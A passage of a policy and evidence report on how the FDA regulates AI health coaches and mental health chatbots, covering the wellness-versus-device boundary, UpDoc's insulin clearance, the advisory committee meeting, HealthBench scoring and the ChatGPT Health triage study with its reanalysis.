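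Makers could also invoke freedom of speech, arguing that a chatbot's answers are words and that nobody should need a permit to publish words. Section 801.4 gives this argument little support. It allows the FDA to use a company's oral and written statements as evidence of what the company is selling, as the agency did when it quoted WHOOP's phrase "medical-grade". But a chatbot's output is itself text, so a court would also have to decide whether an answer composed for one patient is speech, like a page in a medical encyclopedia, or part of how a product functions, like the reading on a thermometer. The regulation does not address that question.

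Access to advice matters to how the FDA weighs benefits against risks and how much evidence it asks for, but a lack of alternatives has no bearing on whether a product is a device. Some argue that many people have no other source of advice. "The reality is millions of people are using these tools," Karin Andrea Stephan, chief executive of the mental health chatbot company Earkick, said in a story carried by Fortune (2025). That may be a good reason to regulate lightly. But increasing access can even count toward a product being a device, because the FDA's briefing defines digital mental health devices to include products for psychiatric conditions whose uses "increase a patient's access to mental health professionals".

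The FDA may choose not to enforce the rules, but anyone who makes this last reply accepts that the product is a device and still needs a policy that covers it. In its briefing, the FDA wrote that it intends to oversee device software that could endanger patients if it failed to work as intended, and that the same approach applies to generative AI. Its published examples of software for which it does not enforce the rules are narrow, such as reminders and fixed checklists. An assistant that reads a medical record and composes an answer about a new symptom does considerably more than any of them. Martin and Peile write that the FDA leaves such chatbots unregulated, but this describes the agency's practice, not a stated policy that covers the products. Their view that the FDA "should be obligated" to act is a proposal, not current law.

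Much depends on whether the FDA gives more weight to a maker's claims or to what its product does. Alexandra Sumner, a lawyer at a medical device company, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* (2026) that classification will now depend less on the data a product collects and more on what its maker claims the data can do. She also noted that the new policy contradicts the WHOOP letter, in which the FDA had treated a blood pressure reading as inherently diagnostic. If claims matter most, OpenAI's careful wording gives it a good defence. But under the WHOOP letter's reasoning, explaining someone's abnormal test result would be hard to separate from diagnosis.

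### Mental health apps offered for wellness

The wellness label is harder to apply to mental health because ordinary and clinical language overlap so much. People say they are depressed when they are sad, or anxious when they are busy. A user under stress and one with an anxiety disorder may type the same first message, but wellness claims can cover only stress.

According to the FDA's briefing, tens of thousands of apps monitor or support mental health. Officials wrote that most of the commercial ones are "consumer wellness apps" that the agency has neither reviewed nor authorized, and that users may not know the difference between these and medical devices. Some apps are medical devices, but the FDA chooses not to enforce its device requirements for them. The briefing's examples include an app that gives people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" to use when their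 anxiety rises, and one that offers reminders and motivation to people recovering from addiction.

General chatbots have probably become more important than either kind of app. The law firm Steptoe notes that therapy and companionship topped a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* ranking of generative AI uses, and that by OpenAI's own figures more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* briefing from the GAO, Congress's audit office.

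Few products have gone through review. In November 2025 the FDA counted fewer than twenty authorized digital mental health devices, which it described as using "non-AI technologies", and most needed a prescription. It had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices and wrote that none was for mental health. But Adam Moen, who writes for the app vendor Veisund, found six AI aids for diagnosing autism on the FDA's own list (*can a chatbot diagnose you?*, 2026).

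*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that the list of AI-enabled devices had grown to 1,614 by September 2026 but included no generative AI product for a mental health condition. The FDA had meanwhile cleared at least one more digital treatment, CT-155, for some symptoms of schizophrenia, but CT-155 is not conversational AI. In November, the GAO confirmed that the FDA still had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies advertise that their chatbots have an FDA designation for faster review, which does not guarantee authorization.

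### The November 2025 advisory committee meeting

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, which does not set policy, how it should evaluate chatbots that provide therapy. For discussion, officials described an imaginary prescription chatbot, built on a large language model, to treat major depression in adults aged 22 and over who were not in therapy. The imaginary patient had become tearful under stress and repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try software alone at home.

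The officials then changed the product in stages. First, its maker would sell it over the counter to people already diagnosed with depression. Next, it would diagnose and treat depression on its own in people who had never seen a professional about it. Then it would do the same for several conditions related to sadness. Finally, the officials asked how the answers would change if the users were children or adolescents.

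Some members saw value in the prescription version, for instance to help patients waiting to see a clinician, but were much less willing to let it work alone. Ray Dorsey, a research director, said a clinician's oversight was almost certainly necessary at first (Craven, 2025, *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*). John Torous, a psychiatrist, said evaluators should assume the worst case for each chatbot until there is proof that it does not lead there. He also asked whether a trial should compare the chatbot with medication, a walk, or a chat about something unrelated.

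Wayne Goodman, another psychiatrist, said the over-the-counter version would make him "very nervous", and he would not consider it for moderate or severe depression without a health care provider. Members wanted randomized trials run independently of the developer, and Dorsey asked for years of safety data on thousands of people. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said members were "so concerned that we don't know what to say" about children, but she also called the lack of care for young people deeply unfair.

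Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), a law firm's account of the meeting, reports that committee members wanted trials to use established measures of depression, exclude as few patients as possible, and count suicidal thoughts and self-injury as safety events. The committee said makers should report how often the chatbot misses such events, test it with a range of simulated users to find its limits, and move from supervised to partly independent use only as the evidence allows. It also called for medical screening before use, one-tap access to urgent help, reminders of the chatbot's purpose, limits on how long people use it, and mandatory incident reporting after release.

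Members discussed the risk of "scope creep", in which people use a device beyond the purpose and settings its maker has validated. A legal summary on Mondaq lists this among their concerns and notes that the increasingly blurry line between wellness apps and devices was a recurring theme in the discussion. Its author thought the committee was slightly more hopeful about software that diagnoses by itself than about software that treats, but Goodman said that even experienced clinicians find depression very difficult to diagnose.

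Makers openly offered every version put to the committee as a way to treat or diagnose an illness, which is not true of most products on the market. Jessica Jackson of the nonprofit Mental Health America said the over-the-counter scenario sounded more like a wellness app than a therapy device, and that the FDA would have to define what it considers therapy. Without that definition, a maker can avoid the committee's demanding standard by offering a very similar conversation as support for stress. The FDA's main public step since then, an August 2026 request for comments on generative AI devices, concerned such devices in general.

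### Why some mental health chatbots closed

Woebot, a chatbot that used techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, launched in 2017 and shut down on June 30, 2025. Its public app was a nonprescription product. The company also sought FDA approval for a separate postpartum depression treatment, which received the agency's Breakthrough designation for promising devices in 2021, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

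Aguilar (2025) reported in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* that the founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the closure on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorization. Meeting them had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. The lack of FDA guidance on testing products based on large language models then added to the uncertainty. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on something new that would avoid the FDA.

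Her account is credible but comes from one side. The public app had operated for eight years without authorization, so the FDA's requirements were more an obstacle to the business Darcy wanted to build than to the app's existence. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* also attributes the closure partly to a wider preference for generative systems over scripted ones like Woebot. Whatever the reasons, a company that had tried to get a product through review gave up and chose to work outside FDA oversight.

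Yara AI, another mental health chatbot, closed over safety concerns. Its co-founder Joe Braidwood wrote that AI becomes "dangerous" when someone in crisis reaches out, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). A wellness label leaves this judgment to the maker rather than a regulator, and another founder with the same evidence might have kept the product on sale.

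Closing a specialized chatbot also has a drawback, because its users may turn to a general one. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, a survey study of one such withdrawal, states that millions already use general chatbots for emotional support, while tools designed for that purpose face the highest regulatory barriers. This is a serious objection to stricter review of specialized products alone, and equally a reason to examine how general chatbots respond when people bring them the same problems.

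### Which coaches avoid review, and on what basis

Coaches lawfully avoid review when they keep to functions that the Act excludes, such as Google Health Coach's advice on bedtimes and training. The product's use of medical records is harder to classify, because that depends on whether the coach only summarizes a record or interprets it to identify or manage a disease.

Other coaches avoid review because the FDA does not enforce its device rules against them. They include coaches that encourage exercise as part of living well with diabetes, teach a coping skill to people with diagnosed anxiety, or support people in recovery from addiction. Their makers are acting in good faith, but they depend on policies that the agency can revise.

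ChatGPT's health answers are a disputed case, at least when a user asks what a symptom or test result means. Under the better reading of 801.4, interpreting a person's own results from connected records is partly a device function, because both the design and the advertising indicate a medical purpose. But OpenAI has a real defence in its disclaimer, ChatGPT's general purpose and the FDA's relaxed approach to wellness claims. The evidence for a device function is also much weaker when users type health questions into a general chatbot that has no access to their records.

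The legal status of therapy-style chatbots offered for stress or low mood is also disputed, because it depends on where support ends and therapy begins. A chatbot offered to treat depression is much more clearly a medical device, and as of November 2026 the FDA had not authorized any.

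## What must be shown before release

UpDoc, the prescription insulin coach, is the best-documented example of a conversational health product that has gone through FDA review. The FDA received the submission on September 29, 2025, and cleared the product 85 days later. A company can sell a wellness coach without submitting anything to the FDA. But the difference in clinical evidence is smaller than one might expect, because UpDoc's maker did not submit a clinical trial either. It submitted engineering documents and usability tests for a product that can do very little on its own.

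### How UpDoc divides the work

The FDA's public *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes UpDoc, which the agency cleared for adults with type 2 diabetes. People with type 1 should not use it. A clinician sets it up through a web portal by choosing the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose range and the rule for adjusting the dose. The clinician also decides what the patient should do about non-emergency high or low readings. At home, the patient speaks, chats or types to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken.

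The software's UpDoc Agent holds the conversation, and its Clinical Service calculates the dose. Suppose a woman takes 20 units of insulin each evening and her morning glucose has been above target all week. The agent asks for today's reading and whether she took last night's dose. The Clinical Service then applies her clinician's rule, which might be to add two units, and the agent tells her to take 22. By default, one adjustment cannot exceed 20%, so the most it could recommend is 24.

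The rules for symptoms are even stricter. In a summary that the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, the company wrote that UpDoc "does not interpret or diagnose symptoms". It only records whether they are present. If the woman reports a symptom that her treatment plan covers, the software follows the plan and may change the dose. For any other symptom, it locks and tells her to seek medical attention.

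This design prevents the language model from inventing an insulin dose, but the model can still pass on incorrect information. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, identifies this as the main risk. If the woman says "one sixteen" and the agent records 160, a correct calculation could still raise her dose when it should not. The 20% limit makes a single mistake less dangerous, but four 20% increases in a row would double the dose unless it reached the clinician's maximum first.

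The public record contains little about how well the agent avoids such mistakes. The FDA's decision summary never mentions a language model. The claim that UpDoc uses "patient-facing large language models" comes from the company's press release (UpDoc, 2026). Innolitics found no model name, version or settings in the FDA's public documents, and was not certain that the press release concerned the same clearance. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, links the press release to the clearance. FDA reviewers may have seen more than the agency published, but outsiders cannot tell how they judged the conversation.

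### What the company submitted

For its 510(k) submission, UpDoc's maker compared the product with d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator that the FDA cleared in February 2019. Innolitics' *d-Nav System*, which includes the full text of d-Nav's submission summary, shows that d-Nav's maker had compared it with My Insulin Doser, which ran on the web, a PC or a Palm Pilot. All three products belong to the regulatory category "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", even though the name refers to lung function.

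The comparison with d-Nav is informative about how UpDoc calculates doses, because both products use glucose readings and a clinician's instructions to work out the next dose, and both limit how much it can change. It is much less informative about conversation, because d-Nav's users enter their data on a keypad. The company presented voice and chat mainly as another way to enter data, and concluded that UpDoc raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness. The FDA agreed that the two products were substantially equivalent.

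The evidence consisted of software, cybersecurity and usability testing. The FDA treated the software as a "major level of concern", its highest category under guidance from 2005, because bad dosing advice could seriously harm a patient. The company had to show that it had matched each requirement to a test, tested the situations it expected, and analyzed and reduced hazards. In the usability study, clinicians and adults with type 2 diabetes tried the critical tasks. The FDA concluded that they could use UpDoc without errors that would compromise safety, but it did not publish the number of participants or the mistakes they made.

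The FDA's reviewers wrote "Not applicable" under "Clinical Studies", and the company wrote in its summary, "No clinical testing was performed." This is common for AI-enabled devices. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, a software vendor's report, cites a review of 691 cleared devices in which only 1.6% had randomized trial data.

### The Stanford insulin trial

Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in a randomized trial, reported in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*. The trial tested a voice program on an Amazon smart speaker at four Stanford primary care clinics. Of the 330 people screened, 32 adults with type 2 diabetes completed enrollment. Half used the program for eight weeks. Clinicians adjusted the other half's insulin as usual, and those patients also received a speaker,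 which only reminded them to fill in a log.

Patients in the program group spent about two minutes a day reporting their fasting glucose and insulin use. The program then gave them a dose under a plan that their clinician had approved. Their results were much better than those of the comparison group:

| Result over eight weeks | Voice program (16 people) | Usual care (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the best insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
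| Reached the glucose goal | 13 people (81%) | 4 people (25%) |
| Average share of insulin doses taken | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Average change in fasting glucose | Down 45.9 mg/dL | Up 23.0 mg/dL |
| Average number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of non-severe low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

No one in either group had a severe episode of high or low blood sugar. Participants in both groups saw diabetes professionals about 1.3 times on average, so extra appointments do not explain the difference, but more frequent dose changes probably do. The trial cannot show how much the conversation helped, because no participant used a similar program without a voice.

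The trial was also small and short, and everyone knew who was using the program. Most of the data came from the patients. Nayak and colleagues could not tell whether people in the comparison group had skipped their insulin or just not logged it. They also noted that glucose levels worsened in that group, which may have made the program look more effective than it was.

The trial did not test UpDoc and was not part of the evidence for its clearance. The researchers described their program as "rules based and deterministic", meaning that the same inputs always produced the same instructions. The program did not use a large language model. In Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, Sharif Vakili, one of the researchers and now UpDoc's chief executive, described it as a research system that "wasn't UpDoc at that time". Digital Health Insights' *With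 UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports that the company began three months after the trial ended.

The trial does support the general approach of letting software adjust insulin between appointments under a clinician's plan. The company also used the trial to promote the product, writing in its press release that its platform "follows a landmark clinical trial led by its founders". A hospital manager who reads that alongside news of the clearance could easily conclude that the FDA had reviewed the trial as proof that UpDoc works.

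The history of d-Nav is similar. Its maker submitted no clinical trial data to the FDA, but a randomized trial with 181 patients appeared in the *Lancet* the month d-Nav was cleared (Muoio, *Hygieia's cloud-based insulin titration app wins 510(k) clearance*). In both cases, the best evidence that patients might benefit came from outside the FDA's review.

### Changes the FDA approved in advance

Software makers update their products often, and some changes to a cleared device require a new submission. A maker can avoid some of these submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which describes planned changes and how the maker will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.

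UpDoc's plan covers five kinds of change: default settings and clinical definitions, references to insulin products, dosing features, the user interface, and ways of entering data. The updated software must pass every automated test and keep its fixed dosing logic. Data from a new source, such as Apple's health app, must exactly match what the patient would have typed.

The plan does not list a change of language model, so the company would have to judge whether a new model could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the company would need a new clearance. Otherwise, the company would still have to review, approve and document the change internally.

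The plan allows new languages, such as Spanish and Mandarin, as improvements to the user interface. Adding a language to a conversational product is a bigger change than translating an ordinary form, because the model may misunderstand spoken numbers or descriptions of symptoms more often in one language than in another. The company would need to test each language for these errors, since even perfect scores on arithmetic tests would not reveal them.

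### What the device duties would catch

Clearance is only one of the obligations of device status. In its letter, the FDA reminded UpDoc's maker that it must also register, follow the manufacturing quality rules, label the product truthfully and report harm after release. The agency added that clearance did not mean it had found the company compliant with those rules.

Quality management covers how a company runs its work, including who approves a release and what happens after a complaint. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) describes the current rule, which took effect on February 2, 2026, and adopts the international standard ISO 13485. FDA inspectors can now read a maker's internal audits and its audits of suppliers, which the old rule let companies withhold. Many makers of AI health coaches rent their foundation model from another company, so an inspector could ask whether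 and how they checked that supplier.

Risk analysis requires the maker to list what could go wrong, how badly it could hurt someone, and what will reduce the danger. A team analyzing a fitness coach might realize that a user with chest pain could ask it for a breathing exercise, and add a rule for that situation. UpDoc's lock for unexpected symptoms is a good example. But this method catches only the dangers people think of, and users can bring almost anything to an open-ended coach.

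Software verification checks that the program does what its specification requires. It would catch errors such as mixing up two glucose units, averaging the wrong week or omitting a user's allergy when the coach shortens its notes. It is harder to apply to a language model's replies, because the model may answer the same question well once and badly the next time, so passing one test proves little. The maker has to ask each question many times, in different words, and decide in advance how many bad answers are too many.

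Usability testing shows what people do with the product. If a coach correctly writes "contact your care team today", users might assume that it has already done so, a mistake that engineers who know the product would probably never make. But usability studies usually involve few people and a fixed set of tasks, so they are unlikely to reveal a dangerous answer that appears once in 5,000 conversations.

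Labelling rules limit what the maker can promise. They would bar a company that tested its coach on healthy adults from advertising it to pregnant women. They also require the maker to state who should not use the product, as UpDoc's maker does for people with type 1 diabetes.

Change control could catch a problem that is especially likely with AI health coaches. A maker might switch to a newer foundation model that writes more warmly but recommends urgent care less often. Users might like it better, and the maker would not see the problem in its sales figures. If the maker had to repeat its safety tests and record the results before each release, it would have a good chance of noticing.

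These duties make a company write down what it expects its product to do, test whether it does, and keep records an inspector can read, but they don't guarantee good advice.

### What a wellness coach must show

The maker of a wellness coach does not have to show the FDA anything before release, either because the software falls outside the definition of a device or because the agency does not enforce its requirements for devices in this case. Other agencies' privacy rules may still apply.

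The FDA does not treat coverage by its wellness policy as evidence that a product is safe or effective, so a maker that advertised its coach as "approved under the FDA's wellness policy" would be misleading its customers.

Makers can run the same tests voluntarily, and some do. But they choose the questions, the passing score and whether to publish the results, and no FDA reviewer asks to see the failures.

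### What "validated" means

The wellness policy calls for only one kind of evidence, validation of sensor estimates that mimic clinical values such as blood pressure, and it sets no specific requirements for that validation. Aneesh Deoras said at the FDA's town hall that a maker can run its own tests or publish results in a peer-reviewed journal. The FDA encourages makers to publish their results and consider existing standards. If a maker keeps the results private, the agency may ask for a summary.

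That lets the maker largely decide how to test its product. One company might compare its wristband with a medical cuff on several hundred people of different ages, skin tones and blood pressures. Another might test 30 healthy employees sitting still. Both could describe their readings as validated, and a buyer could not tell the difference unless the companies published the details of their tests.

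Validating a reading, however well, does not validate the coach's advice. Suppose a wristband estimates a man's blood pressure at 142 over 88, and a good cuff gives 141 over 87 a minute later, so the reading is accurate. The coach then writes, "Your blood pressure is up after two short nights. Try going to bed earlier." But the man began taking decongestant tablets on Monday, and they can raise blood pressure. The coach never asked about medicines, so it gave him a plausible but wrong explanation.

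The maker can validate the reading by comparing two numbers, but validating the advice requires testing whether the coach asks the right questions, reaches a reasonable conclusion and recognizes when the man needs a doctor. The maker should also check what users do after getting the advice, since the man might go to bed early and keep taking the tablets. The wellness policy limits what the coach may say about disease and treatment but requires none of these tests.

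Many coaches have no sensor. If the man typed his cuff reading into a chatbot, its maker would have no measurement to validate, so the requirement for validated values would not affect the chatbot, even though the advice could be identical.

### The costs and rewards of clearance

Government fees are a modest part of the cost of clearance for a large company. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists a fee of $28,653 for a 510(k) submission in fiscal year 2027, or $7,163 for a small business. A De Novo request, for a new kind of device that has no suitable comparison, costs $191,020, or $47,755 for a small business. Companies with sales of $100 million or less can qualify for the lower fees. Most device makers also pay $13,785 a year to register.

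Preparing the evidence and running a quality system probably cost much more, because they require specialist staff for as long as the product is on sale. Review times are also hard to predict. The FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc and 202 to clear d-Nav. Another insulin calculator took 454 days, according to 510k Database's *K160673 Insulin Algorithms System*. Even an 85-day wait may be difficult for a company that has to replace its language model every few months.

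The review route also affects what a company must do before release. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA received 4,151 510(k) submissions and only 69 De Novo requests, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. A coach that resembles an old dose calculator can use the 510(k) route. The maker of an unusual product may have to pay the higher De Novo fee and help the agency decide what evidence it needs. This rewards companies for making a new coach as similar to an old device as possible.

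In return, the maker of a cleared product can make medical claims. UpDoc's maker can offer to manage insulin for people with diabetes, which no wellness coach may do. Clearance also helps persuade hospitals. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that health systems respected the company for going through the FDA process, though physicians still double-check the software. According to IntuitionLabs, Rohit Chandra, who heads digital work at Cleveland Clinic, called the clearance "an important factor" in the hospital's decision to try UpDoc.

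These rewards are worth much less to a company that sells sleep and fitness advice directly to consumers. Its customers rarely ask for clearance, and a carefully worded wellness claim may attract nearly as many of them as a medical one. The FDA's 2026 revision further weakened the incentive by letting makers of wellness wristbands show validated blood pressure values. A company that seeks clearance pays for the evidence, while a competitor can immediately start selling a similar coach as a wellness product.

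### How much UpDoc shows about open-ended coaches

UpDoc's product is so narrow that it provides almost no evidence about the advice given by coaches that will discuss anything. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* attributes its clearance to "keeping the model away from the decisions". UpDoc's tests therefore cannot show whether a language model can safely explain a blood test or decide how urgent a symptom is. Innolitics thinks that products for open-ended diagnosis, or for judging urgency without fixed criteria, may need more clinical evidence or the De Novo route.

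The objection is weaker against the duties themselves, because a company does not need a narrow product to record complaints, repeat its safety tests before changing models or check that users understand a warning. Those duties would arguably be more useful for an open-ended coach, whose maker knows less about what users will ask.

A general coach could also reuse part of UpDoc's basic design by handing certain topics, such as insulin doses or chest pain, to fixed rules and leaving the rest to the language model. It would first have to recognize those topics in ordinary speech, including when someone describes chest pain as "a bit of heartburn". UpDoc's simplest protection is to lock whenever a patient mentions a symptom outside the plan, which is practical because it has only one job. A general coach that did the same would shut down in the middle of many ordinary conversations, so its maker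 would need to show that it can tell a harmless symptom from a dangerous one. That would require tests of the conversation itself, which the FDA first began to outline publicly in its August 2026 discussion paper.

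## What tests of coaches have found

The maker of a wellness coach can release it without showing the FDA how well it holds a conversation, so the evidence comes from tests that developers choose to run and from tests by outside academics. In OpenAI's own comparisons, recent models answer well-written medical questions about as well as doctors do. Somewhat older models did much worse when ordinary people had to describe the problem. Very few trials have measured whether anyone's health improved, and much of the evidence concerns research versions or foundation models on their own, not coaches on sale.

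### Google's personal health agent

Diaz (2026), in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, reported that a study published in *Nature* in October found Google's agent did better than Gemini, the company's general model, on personal health tasks but showed safety gaps in 17% of summaries. The study appears to be the journal version of a 2025 preprint by Heydari and colleagues. The research agent in the preprint ran on Gemini 2.0 models and combined three specialized programs: a data analyst, a medical expert and a coach.

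The preprint describes ten tests, which took about 1,100 hours of human work. Data scientists graded 354 plans for analyzing a user's data, and software engineers checked the agent's code. The agent's medical part answered 2,145 multiple-choice questions. In the largest test, 20 ordinary users rated conversations about the health goals in 50 user profiles, and five coaching experts separately rated the same kind of conversation. The team used Fitbit data that about 1,200 people had agreed to share.

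These tests mostly measured whether the agent was knowledgeable, personal and good at coaching. Recognizing an emergency was not the stated goal of any of the ten. Five physicians contributed 77 of the hours, all in one test where they judged how the agent interpreted laboratory results, wearable data and health surveys for 30 profiles.

The 17% may come from that test, since it is the closest match to Diaz's description. It is a share of summaries, so it does not mean that the agent endangered one user in six. Its seriousness depends on what the raters counted as a gap, which could be anything from omitting a routine suggestion to see a doctor to overlooking a dangerously high potassium result that could kill someone.

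*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) describes Google's test of a newer research version. The agent received a user's details, averages of their wearable data, and predictions from SensorFM, a model for sensor data. Its instructions began by stating that it was "not a doctor". Clinicians graded its replies on context, personalization, justifiability, relevance and harm. Grading harm is an improvement because a relevant, personalized reply can still be dangerous.

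Neither study tested Google Health Coach, the product on sale, and Google has since released several newer Gemini models. Winslow and colleagues proposed grading the earlier trial coach's replies on safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalization. These criteria are sensible, but a buyer would also want the released version's scores, especially how often it misses an urgent symptom. TechRadar's *'Nonstop lies from the AI'* reports complaints from some users that the coach makes things up.

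### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, OpenAI's main health test, contains 5,000 realistic scenarios in 49 languages and about 48,000 grading criteria, or roughly ten per scenario, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Physicians wrote the criteria, and an AI model, GPT-4.1, decides which of them each answer meets. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

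Each criterion adds or subtracts points. Suppose a woman writes that her father's face is drooping on one side. A response might earn 10 points for telling her to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the drooping started, and lose 8 for suggesting she wait to see if it passes. A response that only tells her to call an ambulance earns 10 of a possible 15 points, or 67%. If it also suggests waiting, it earns 2 points, or 13%.

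Long answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI adjusts scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, a newer version built around the work of clinicians, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by about 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these length-adjusted scores, out of 100:

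| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

Scores on the original HealthBench have barely moved. OpenAI believes this version is close to a "noise ceiling", where the remaining differences in score are weak evidence of quality, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. It found that gains on the Professional version were much better at predicting gains on held-out tests. That is a good reason to prefer the Professional version for comparing models, but it is a worse match for health coaches, because their users are not clinicians.

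Doctors also took the Professional test. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that they scored 43.7 with unlimited time and web access, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians. The eleven-point difference between two setups of the same model is large, and it suggests that a foundation model's score is a poor guide to how well a coach built on it, with its own instructions and tools, will perform.

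OpenAI built HealthBench, trains the models and publishes the scores. In September 2026 it corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores after finding that it had set up the evaluation wrongly. An outsider reading the original scores would have had little chance of spotting the mistake.

### OpenAI's comparison with doctors

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test closer to the company's consumer product. Physicians answered representative health conversations using the internet but not AI. Other physicians then compared their answers with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The reviewers rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of the physicians and the older models on every criterion. GPT-5.5 Instant also missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for information it needed.

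This is strong evidence that the model writes good replies. Free ChatGPT users had access to the model, so the result is more relevant to the public than a score for an expensive research model. But doctors don't normally treat people by writing a single reply, and the reviewers judged the text without seeing what a patient did next. The health section of the later GPT-6 Astra card has new HealthBench scores but no repeat of this comparison.

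OpenAI also monitors live conversations for possible factual errors. It reported that the share of health responses with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months. That could mean from 10% to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%. With billions of health messages a week, even 0.29% would be millions of flagged replies. Most might be trivial, since the monitor checks for inaccuracy, not harm.

### The ChatGPT Health triage study

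The best-known outside test examined whether ChatGPT Health sends people to the right level of care. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested the product itself, which was then on limited release. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, about six weeks after the product's launch.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health that involved 960 interactions. Clinicians wrote 60 cases across 21 specialties, and three physicians decided how urgent each was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The team presented each case in 16 variations. Some changed the patient's race or gender, some added a friend who played down the symptoms, and others removed the patient's insurance or transport. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for staying at home,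 B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now.

It rated 51.6% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It did well on textbook cases such as stroke, but less well on worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In one asthma case, it listed early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

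It also recommended more care than necessary for 64.8% of the people who could safely have stayed at home. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reported that the product told these people to seek immediate care, but this seems to be a mistake. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the product sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency room and mostly suggested steps such as a doctor's appointment. Unnecessary appointments waste money and time, but they are a much smaller problem than unnecessary ambulances.

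The results for suicide risk were more alarming. The banner with a crisis line number appeared in only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. It appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a person described how they planned to hurt themselves.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company told Medical Economics that people normally answer follow-up questions and add context, and that it was still improving the product before a wider release. But Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that a product that fails with clean clinical information is unlikely to do better with real patients' incomplete messages.

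### What the 51.6% consists of

OpenAI had a good point about the method, although its two statements included no test results to support it. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the study's released data and found that the 51.6% comes from four of the 60 cases, the only ones with D as their sole acceptable answer. Each of the four had 16 variations, which produced 64 answers in total, 33 of them too low.

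Two of the four cases describe asthma and two describe ketoacidosis. The asthma cases account for 28 of the 33 errors, and ChatGPT Health got ketoacidosis wrong in only 5 of 32 answers. The under-triage rate also excludes the strokes and severe allergic reactions that ChatGPT Health handled correctly. "Usually under-triages one kind of asthma attack" is therefore closer to what the study found than "under-triages half of emergencies."

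Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the 60 cases to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original prompt and a version rewritten as a patient might put it, and had the models answer in either prose or a single letter. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also converted all the prose answers into letters.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
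|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Single letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The same models under-triaged the same four cases between 17% and 50% of the time, depending on how the researchers asked and scored the question. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to pick a lettered option, but recommended it all 25 times when it could write freely. The test's format can evidently make the results better or worse.

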